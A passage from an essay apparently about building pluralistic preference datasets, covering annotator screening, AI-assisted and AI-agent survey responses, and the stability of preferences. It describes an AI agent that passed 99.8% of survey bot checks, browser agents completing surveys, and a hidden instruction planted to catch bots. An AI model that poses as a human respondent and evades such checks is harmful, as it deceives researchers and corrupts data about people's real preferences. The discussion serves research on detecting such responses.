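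They then tested such questions on 90 annotators from Prolific. Annotators who got all the golden questions right agreed with the dataset's labels on the other questions more often than those who made a mistake. This gap was wider than for ordinary attention checks, so the golden questions were better at identifying annotators who agreed less with the labels. However, the researchers measured quality by agreement with existing labels, so an attentive person with unusual preferences could fail the golden questions and also look inaccurate on the rest.

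One of their models of annotators shows how this happens. An annotator makes a real judgment with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin, so the chance of giving the expected answer is

θ × p + (1 − θ) × ½

where p is the chance that an attentive person gives it. This is the mixture formula again, applied to one person's answers. Suppose p is 95 per cent in the population as a whole but 60 per cent in a minority. A fully attentive member of the minority gives the expected answer 60 per cent of the time. A company that assumes p is 95 per cent for everyone would solve the equation and get θ = 0.22, and conclude that this person was flipping a coin on nearly four questions out of five.

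Liu and colleagues want companies to pay a bonus to annotators who pass. This rewards effort when questions have a real answer, but when preferences are contested, it would also reward people for guessing the majority view and hiding their own.

Treating disagreement with the majority as a general sign of carelessness would do even more damage. Suppose that, on each of the invented project's 20 prompts, most people in a country choose the majority's answer 80 per cent of the time. The 90 real members of the minority choose it 20 per cent of the time, and the 30 false members choose at random. The organisers remove everyone who sides with the majority on fewer than 10 prompts. This rule removes hardly anyone from the majority, but it removes about 12 of the 30 false members and, on average, more than 89 of the 90 real ones. Almost all the remaining data for the minority would then come from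 the 18 or so false members who were left.

Organisers can still check attention without judging anyone's values, for example by including a pair in which one answer is about the father and the other is about repairing a bicycle. They should first try the pair on known members of each group and drop it if any group often fails, because researchers can misjudge their own checks. Kay discarded one of his pairs of "opposites" after noticing that the two statements meant much the same thing.

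Researchers can also check whether a participant favours one answer position. If software randomises the order separately for each prompt, an attentive participant should choose the first answer about half the time, whatever their views. Over 20 pairs, they have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of picking the same position 18 or more times. This check detects people who always click in the same place, but misses those who click at random. People who see no difference between the answers might also click in one place, which is another reason to offer a "no difference" option.

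The organisers should set these rules before looking at anyone's preferences, and keep the excluded records with the reason for each exclusion. They can then publish every group's results with and without the flagged participants. If the minority's share for A falls from 27.5 to 24.3 per cent after screening, readers can see how much that figure depends on the organisers' judgment about which participants were genuine. The organisers should keep participants who contradict an earlier choice, since honest people sometimes do that too.

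## Answers written or assisted by AI

A participant in the invented project could paste the daughter's question and both candidate answers into ChatGPT, ask which is better and choose that one. They would pass the attention checks, and the project would record the language model's preference as the participant's own.

A human participant may consult a chatbot about some of the questions. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, can complete a whole study by itself. These two problems differ in how common they are and in what prevents them.

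Help from a chatbot doesn't always spoil an answer. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that some participants only want a translation or better wording. If a carer chooses home care herself and asks ChatGPT to put her reasons into English, the preference is still hers, and a project that threw out her record would lose a view it needs.

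### What ChatGPT histories show

Most estimates of AI use rely on what participants admit or on software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) instead used the ChatGPT conversation histories of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They matched these histories with records of when each member started and finished each study. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

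Members had sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 of these submissions, but often about something else. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the exchanges and counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied an answer or a material part of one. This left 7,100 submissions, or 1.0 per cent of the total (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3 per cent). The rate did not detectably rise over the three years.

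About 68 per cent of the members had used ChatGPT for help at least once. Twenty-one people, 5 per cent of the sample, made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Most help covered only part of a study. Forty per cent of assisted submissions involved a single exchange, and in the others the time between the first and last messages was typically 29 per cent of the study's duration.

People also use ChatGPT for the kinds of answers that preference studies collect. In the assisted submissions, it helped with subjective or personal answers, such as attitudes, preferences and evaluations, in 55 per cent of cases, and with fixed formats, such as choices and ratings, in 53 per cent. These percentages cover only assisted submissions, so they don't show how often people get help in preference studies, where the rate could be above or below 1 per cent.

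Researchers approved payment for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions and 99.7 per cent of the others. In 60 cases, the exchange with ChatGPT contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and the researchers paid in all of them.

#### What the histories leave out

About 76 per cent of the 408 members used another chatbot more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those conversations, which would make the 1 per cent figure too low. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users may make it too high, since only about 63 per cent of Prolific members in a separate survey used ChatGPT weekly. The researchers can't say which effect is larger.

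The sample may also be biased. Of 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study, 425 agreed to share their Prolific records. People who had used ChatGPT to answer Prolific studies may have refused, although those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much overall as those who agreed. The histories also don't show what members finally submitted. One of the researchers checked 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the automatic label on 88.

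Self-reports gave a different result. In July 2026, the researchers surveyed a new sample of 2,500 Prolific members. They asked some directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11 per cent said yes. The rest took a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. Some lists included an extra statement about using AI, and the difference in average count between the two groups estimates the share of people who had used it. This estimate was 14 per cent, not clearly different from the result of the direct question.

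If the weekly ChatGPT users in that survey had behaved like the 408 members, at least 43 per cent of the sample (0.63 × 0.68) would have used AI at some point. Experience may explain part of the gap, since the 408 members averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Some respondents had probably also forgotten using AI or didn't want to say so. For a collector, the share of submissions that involved AI matters more than the share of people who have ever used it, and the histories are the best evidence of that share.

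### Why other estimates are higher

The first widely discussed estimate came from a test in June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 33 to 46 per cent of the workers' summaries as synthetic, depending on the confidence threshold. Because there were only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 per cent.

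A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that 33 to 35 per cent of the summaries were synthetic (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

In the pilot study that Rilla and colleagues describe, 45 per cent of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of their answers were clearly written by a chatbot. The researchers write that their laboratory saw AI involvement in up to 45 per cent of submissions, but people also copy text to look up a word or save a draft. In the Prolific summary task, the classifier labelled as synthetic 55 per cent of the summaries from workers who had copied text. If the same held in the pilot, about a quarter of all participants would have copied text and submitted a synthetic answer.

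*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a more ordinary questionnaire about privacy and drones, with both open and multiple-choice questions. The study flagged participants who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI.

| Study | Platform | Task | Sign of AI use | Estimate |
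|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, 2023 | Summarising medical abstracts | Trained classifier | 33–46% of 46 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summarising medical abstracts | Trained classifier | 33–35% of 168 |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific | One page with an open question | Any copying or pasting | 45% (an upper bound) |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Privacy survey | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% of 50 |
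| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Privacy survey | Copying and pasting, or admission | 84% of 49 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | All studies the members took | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of 712,930 |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the spread in these rates. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarization because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over all the tasks their members did, and found more AI assistance in longer and better-paid studies. The two results are compatible. If 3 per cent of all submissions were for tasks as tempting as the summaries, and people used AI for 30 per cent of those, such tasks alone would produce an overall rate of 0.9 per cent.

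Xu and Malkin found a tenfold difference in AI use between MTurk and Prolific, although the survey and entry requirements were the same. Their MTurk sample had other problems, since 41 per cent of participants came from closely related internet addresses. The Prolific figure of 8 per cent is only 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 2 to 19 per cent.

Estimates of AI use depend on the detection method, even when the people and the task are the same. In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues measured AI use in three ways among participants who had no restrictions. The estimate was 27.6 per cent from a classifier, 15.8 per cent from participants' own reports, and 10.9 per cent from strict signs, such as an impossibly fast summary or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page.

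Researchers also differ in what they count as AI assistance. Xu and Malkin included any open-ended answer written with a model's help, even if the model only corrected the grammar. Sehgal and colleagues excluded help that only edited or translated what the participant had already said.

The invented project would fall between these extremes. Choosing between two short answers takes little work, so participants would have little temptation to use AI. The written reasons, at about 60 words each, look more like the tasks in which AI use was common.

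### Agents that complete whole surveys

In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood warned about AI agents in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). He built an artificial respondent that answered surveys on its own. It passed 99.8 per cent of checks, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concludes in the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

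Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but object that this doesn't show agents operating undetected inside a panel. To do that, an agent would need an account with a believable history, and would have to pass identity checks, device checks and searches for unusual patterns across many studies. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can test his central claims independently. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. Andrew Gordon, one of its five writers, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company.

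Both objections have some force, but the first concerns how common agents are, which Westwood's experiment could not measure. Gordon, Rothschild and others tried to measure this in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the study that also ranked platforms by data quality. Their automatic check of each person's browser environment flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk and 1 per cent or fewer on every other platform.

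Before the study, the check had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and had not flagged any of the 124 completed by people, Gordon told Retraction Watch. But the 125 surveys came from only five systems, so they provide little evidence that the check can catch agents built to avoid detection. Most of the flagged responses in the study were poor, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly all measures. Gordon infers that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The same pattern would appear if the check caught crude bots and missed good agents.

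Westwood declined an invitation to join the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders couldn't verify the claims because the company had not released its detection tool. Each side has criticised the other for withholding the software behind its main result. Publishing either program might help people cheat, but independent researchers could test both under a confidentiality agreement.

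A competing preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher rates. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people the researchers tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the humans online, the true rates would be about 4 to 40 per cent. These estimates may be too high, because people who click carelessly at home may fail more often than people tested in person.

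Both studies found that platforms differ enormously. The share of agents on the better platforms remains uncertain, with estimates ranging from under 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Organisers who use one of these platforms should worry more about people consulting chatbots than about agents, especially for written answers.

### What AI answers do to preference data

Like answers from false participants, AI answers shift a recorded share by mixing in choices from a second source. They pull the share towards the option the chatbot tends to choose, whereas random clicks pull it towards 50 per cent.

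Suppose 40 per cent of people in one country would choose visiting carers (A) over a residential home (B), while a chatbot chooses A 90 per cent of the time.

| AI answers among all answers | Recorded share for A | Score gap in favour of A after Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 |
| 1% | 40.5% | −0.38 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 35% | 57.5% | +0.30 |

With 600 participants, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so if AI wrote or assisted with 1 per cent of the answers, the effect would be too small to detect or do harm. At 10 per cent, the error from these answers exceeds the margin, and above 20 per cent, the recorded majority switches to A. A reward model trained on this data would then score A higher, even though most people rejected it.

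The same process makes groups look more alike. If 80 per cent choose A in one country and 20 per cent in the other, contamination of 35 per cent in both would raise the shares to 83.5 and 44.5 per cent. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 39, mostly because of the change in the country that disagrees with the chatbot. Earlier evidence that models' English answers lean towards secular and self-expression values suggests that the distortion would be greatest for people who don't share those values.

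Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations by other researchers that fit this arithmetic. In one, AI assistance in 10 per cent of responses reduced the measured effect of an experimental treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the reduction expected if the treatment had no effect on the assisted answers. In the other, assistance in 4.4 per cent of responses inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, which implies that AI and human answers differed by about 52 points.

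#### Choices and written reasons

AI use probably distorts written reasons more than choices. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined four of their own surveys, which had recruited mainly on Prolific. Two researchers independently picked out responses that looked AI-written, mostly because different participants had told different stories in nearly the same way. Removing these responses generally left the results of closed questions stable, though some demographic figures changed. The themes drawn from written answers changed more.

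Nobody knew which responses were AI-written, so the clean-up may have removed some responses from real people who wrote alike. The pattern still makes sense, because a fluent paragraph can add several themes, whereas a click records only one choice.

Xu and Malkin found such differences in the drone survey. Flagged participants mentioned a median of four themes in an open answer, while the others mentioned a median of one. Requests for data to be deleted appeared in only 11 per cent of the flagged answers, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms.

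Much of the difference between the flagged participants and the others could come from the platforms, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The flagged participants were also less likely to pass an easy reading question (67 per cent, against 91). Current chatbots answer that question correctly, so many of the flagged participants were probably clicking through the multiple-choice questions without reading them or asking a model.

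Uniform reasons are especially harmful in pluralistic data. In the Prolific summary task, texts that the classifier labelled as synthetic scored 46 per cent on a measure of similarity, compared with 27 per cent for human texts. The synthetic texts also kept more of the abstracts' key terms, so they were better by the usual standards of quality. An organiser who rewards long, polished explanations may therefore end up rewarding AI use.

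### Which safeguards work

Many researchers have met the problem without knowing what to do about it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowd workers. Of 100 with experience, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Nearly all of the 44 had expected them, but 10 of those who did took no precautions, half of them because they were unsure how. The most common precautions were warnings and attention checks. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.)

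#### Requests and copy-paste blocks

The second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues is the best test of whether requests reduce AI use. It randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to nine versions of the summary task. The indirect request asked people to write summaries in their own words, and the direct request told them not to use AI. The table shows the classifier's estimates of AI use, as percentages.

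| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with a hurdle cut AI use by a little over 40 per cent. Either one alone had a much smaller effect, and the indirect request had no clear effect. Each version had only about 80 participants, so small differences between versions are not reliable. Chatbots have also become better at reading images since 2023, which makes one of the hurdles less effective.

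Without a hurdle, the request reduced the share of people who admitted using AI from 15.8 to 3.0 per cent, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell by less than 4 points. Telling people not to use AI seems to change what they admit more than what they do, so a low admission rate after such a request is poor evidence that people didn't use AI. People who received the direct request also wrote summaries with fewer key terms.

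When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree to answer without AI, the flagged share was zero, compared with 8 per cent without the request. With 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance. They tested a copy-paste block only on MTurk, where suspected AI use fell from 84 per cent to at least 27.5 per cent. They had to measure it differently with the block in place, because the block removed their main evidence. Another 29 per cent of participants wrote useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying enabled and recording it.

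Requests work better on some agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents on their survey, 30 times for each version.

| Completed surveys out of 30 | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Version asking for human answers only | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When a closing question asked which AI tools had helped, the agents disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. A dishonest user could tell an agent to lie, and agents have changed since February, but the two questions are very easy to add.

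#### Typing records and bot checks

Records of typing, copying and pasting are more useful than guesses about style. In the first Prolific experiment, the classifier labelled 55 per cent of summaries as synthetic when people had copied text and 9 per cent when they hadn't. Copying is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is too weak a sign to justify withholding pay. The time people take is less helpful, because the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took, if anything, longer than the others.

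Organisers of a preference study need to record copying as well as pasting, because a participant can copy two answers into a chatbot, ask it to choose, and click its choice without pasting anything into the study. Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's own detector of AI assistance covers only open-ended questions. Half of the assisted submissions they found, however, involved fixed-format questions. Neither copy-and-paste records nor Prolific's detector can detect a participant who photographs the screen.

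After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues added several checks to the main study. A tick-box test for bots stopped 0.2 per cent of participants, and a score based on browsing behaviour marked 2.7 per cent as suspicious. A hidden instruction that software can read but people normally can't see caught 1.6 per cent. The main study also blocked pasting, and 4.7 per cent still tried to copy or paste, compared with 45 per cent in the pilot, although participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

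The checks mostly flagged different people. Of the 16 people who followed the hidden instruction, only 2 also had suspicious browsing scores. Either each check catches a different kind of cheating or some of the flags are false alarms, and nobody can tell which without knowing who actually cheated. Screen readers used by blind people may also read hidden text aloud, so organisers shouldn't exclude anyone just for following the hidden instruction. Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

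#### Vetting people across studies

When AI use is rare, even a good detector is usually wrong when it flags a submission. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of assisted submissions and 2 per cent of the rest. If 1 per cent of 10,000 submissions are assisted, it flags 90 of them and 198 unassisted ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged submissions are assisted.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signals about each person from many studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the overall rate of AI assistance in their data would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.4 per cent, a cut of about 59 per cent. This is larger than the cut from any request or hurdle in the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, as estimated by a classifier. But Sehgal and colleagues identified those 21 users afterwards, from chat histories that a platform would not have.

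Their figures imply that even the 21 had help on only about 5.5 per cent of submissions. Over 20 submissions, the detector described above would flag such a person 1.4 times on average and a typical member 0.5 times, a difference too small to tell them apart. Over 200 submissions, it would flag them about 14 times and 5 times respectively. Only the platform has that many submissions from each person, so the organisers of the invented project can't do this vetting themselves. They can report suspicious records to the platform and ask, before buying, whether it combines such reports across studies.

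#### Watching people answer

Supervised collection is the strictest option. Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers or live video sessions, and Xu and Malkin mention screen recording as a last resort. Neither group measured how much these methods reduce AI use. Supervision costs more, intrudes on privacy and may change what people say. For example, someone who wants her father to move to a residential home may be reluctant to say so to a stranger.

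The organisers could instead supervise a small sample as a benchmark. If 100 people in each country judged the shared prompts during a video call, a comparison with the 600 unsupervised participants there would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the example with the chatbot that prefers A, the comparison would detect contamination of 35 per cent, which moves the share by 17.5 points, but would often miss contamination of 10 per cent, which moves it by 5. Participants could also share only the survey window and type their choices out of the interviewer's sight, so that the organisers don't mistake the effects of embarrassment for AI use.

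## Telling real disagreement from unstable answers

A participant who reads both answers about the father, works without a chatbot, and reports her choice honestly might still choose differently a week later. She may never have thought about elderly care and have no view to report. She may form a view while reading, based on whichever point strikes her first. Or she may respond to the wording, and prefer "visiting carers" to "strangers coming into the house". The invented project would record a preference in all three cases.

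### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse described the first of these problems in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues, which suggests that many people had no stable opinion to report. Survey researchers call an answer given without a settled view a non-attitude. Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

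In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever seems relevant at the time. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that people may choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Ratings of chatbot answers can conflict with choices between them in a similar way. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about political questions, some of them opposed, and answer from the ones that come to mind.

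A participant might remember a grandmother who hated her residential home, and also a neighbour who lay on the floor all night after a fall. Her choice about the father could depend on which she recalls first. That would make it a constructed preference, which, unlike a non-attitude, still reflects something about what matters to her. If she would choose home care on 75 per cent of occasions, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference.

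### Two questions that both split 60/40

Suppose two of the project's questions split 60/40 between A and B, and the organisers ask everyone again a week later. On the first, each person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A each time, so the chance of making the same choice twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. On the second, views are settled and nearly everyone repeats their choice.

In general,

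repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)² + 2V

where p is the overall share choosing A and V is the variance, across people, of each person's own chance of choosing A. V is 0 on the first question and 0.24 on the second, which brings the repeat rate to 100 per cent.

Repeating a question once doesn't fully show how consistency varies from person to person. A repeat rate of 60 per cent could mean that a fifth of people always choose A and the rest flip a coin, or that half of people choose A 80 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 40 per cent of the time. If everyone answered ten times, about 20 per cent would choose A every time in the first case and about 5 per cent in the second.

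#### Why agreement between people measures something else

Two people picked at random would make the same choice 52 per cent of the time on both questions, because their agreement depends only on the overall split of answers. Low agreement between participants is therefore not evidence that their answers are unstable.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens. On average, two participants agreed on 62 per cent of the pairs. When 13 of the participants reconsidered the 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly, they kept 92.7 per cent of their choices.

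That figure probably overstates how stable the choices were, because participants saw their earlier choice and had to explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their preferences, so people may defend whichever choice they believe they made. It also found that the resulting instability carried over into reward models without visibly changing standard evaluation scores.

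People can also be steady and still disagree about questions less personal than taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rated some again after a substantial delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat was within one point of the original. But different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.45. (Two random ratings on a five-point scale fall within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time, so the test is fairly lenient.)

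*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found something similar when people labelled how one sentence relates to another. They could pick several labels but chose just one in 83 per cent of responses, and much of the variation came from differences between individuals. However, a person who seems sure of an answer may still give a different one later.

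### What repeat tests have found

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, six pairs of patients appeared twice per session among 60 scenarios. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

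Participants split 63 to 37 on one pair of patients. On average, 86 per cent of a person's answers went to the patient that person chose more often. This measure can't fall below 50 per cent, and it would have averaged about 64 per cent over 20 answers if everyone had answered at random each time, with a 63 per cent chance of choosing the more popular patient. The average and the spread across people imply that any two answers by the same person matched about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for random answers. By the formula above, slightly more than half of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between people, and the rest came from people changing their answers.

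Stability was at least 99 per cent on three pairs the researchers had designed to be easy. People changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult or took longer over it. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these changes, especially since the researchers had dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check.

There is less evidence about choices between chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The table gives 95 per cent margins of error in percentage points.

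| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 |

The margins of error are calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. The other 32 per cent of judgments weren't all reversals, because moving to "about the same" also counted as a change.

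The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a clear direction. This filter is risky for pluralistic data, because people differ in how readily they call one option "much better". Among the 20 participants in the study of app screens, the share of choices marked "much better" ranged from under 1 per cent to about 94 per cent, so the same filter would have kept fewer than six of one person's 600 judgments and about 560 of another's.

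### Whether feedback records preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should determine whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
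| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or misunderstood task | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Train on it, using pluralistic methods |

#### The 44 cases from PRISM

To find unstable ratings in PRISM, the researchers looked for participants who had scored near-identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates. However, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical model responses, and scoring different responses differently isn't inconsistent. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the responses also came from the same model.

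The researchers classified these 44 cases themselves, and the paper reports no second coder. For each case, a coder considered the subject, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several standards could apply, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

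Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual exchanges. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their definition, because they had defined non-attitudes partly as answers about content that gives no plausible basis for a preference. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes.

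Some of the 44 may not be true repeats. PRISM participants rated answers within conversations, so the same "You're welcome" could follow useful advice in one conversation and useless advice in another. After the opening turn, they also rated two answers from the same model together, so some identical pairs may come from a single screen. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that rating on a scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

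Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other coders might classify borderline cases differently, and that cases selected for inconsistency can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The 44 cases are good evidence that a few people give wildly different scores to trivial exchanges, but they don't show that 57 per cent of preference data, or of unstable answers about contested values, reflects no preference.

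#### Wording and filtering in PluriHarms

The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings of three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71 per cent of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

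Nobody rated the same request twice, so this tests sensitivity to wording. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find one reactor request more alarming than the other. Large gaps were less common for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5 per cent) than for the reactor requests (24 per cent).

The paper also reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistency has a different meaning here. It is how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, compared with the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who judges each request about self-harm by its details may look less consistent than someone who gives them all the same high score.

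Annotators in the more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings bias the result towards permissiveness. But filtering by consistency may instead remove people who hold a more permissive view. The data don't include repeated ratings of the same request, so they can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

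### Budgeting for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that measuring one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. This scheme suits annotators who each judge 2,000 items. In the invented project, each person makes only 20 judgments, so 5 per cent is one repeat. Pooled across people, these repeats could be used to measure the group's stability, but not any individual's.

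The organisers could instead invite 150 people in each country back after a week to rejudge the 5 shared prompts and 5 of their other prompts. This would add 3,000 judgments to the original 24,000 and cost about £1,350 at 45 pence each. Each shared prompt would get 300 repeat judgments, giving its repeat rate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A rate of 52 per cent would then be easy to distinguish from one near 100, but only just distinguishable from one of 60.

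When participants return after a week, the organisers should hide their earlier choices and reverse the order of the answers. Giving half of them a reworded question and comparing the two halves would show how much the wording adds to the changes. People who remember their first choice will make views look more settled than they are. Conscientious people are more likely to return, which may have the same effect. A longer gap reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for real changes of mind. The organisers should also ask whether anything has changed, because a woman whose own father falls during that week may have a good reason to answer differently.

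*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes an easier check that fits within one session and doesn't ask the same question twice. Someone who prefers home care to a residential home, and a residential home to moving in with the daughter, should also prefer home care to moving in with her. However, a person who answers at random on all three pairs will still pass 75 per cent of the time. An attentive person may fail by judging one pair on safety and another on the father's wishes.

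Repeating a question also can't show whether participants understand it differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may repeat their own choices perfectly. The organisers would have to ask them how they interpreted the word.

### Noise, signal or an end in itself

For decades, researchers who collected labels for language models treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority's label. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argued that researchers shouldn't discard disagreement that arises because a case is difficult, the judgment is subjective or several answers are plausible, since it is informative. She proposed calling it "human label variation".

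Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the range of human values, whether or not it makes a model more accurate. In their example, 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said it was neither implied nor contradicted, and 1 saw a contradiction. The split came from different views of how electronics relates to technology, so a single "correct" label would hide a reasonable reading. When an institution must reach one decision, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do.

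Ghafouri et al. and Xu et al. both want to keep genuine disagreement and remove plain mistakes, such as misclicks, but they differ over doubtful answers. Ghafouri et al. would exclude or give less weight to answers that appear to reflect no real opinion ("non-attitudes"). Xu et al. define label variation as differences between people, which leaves open what to do when one person changes her answer. Their call to release individual labels suggests keeping both of her answers and letting later users of the data decide. They concede that nobody can yet reliably separate variation from error, although annotators' written reasons can help.

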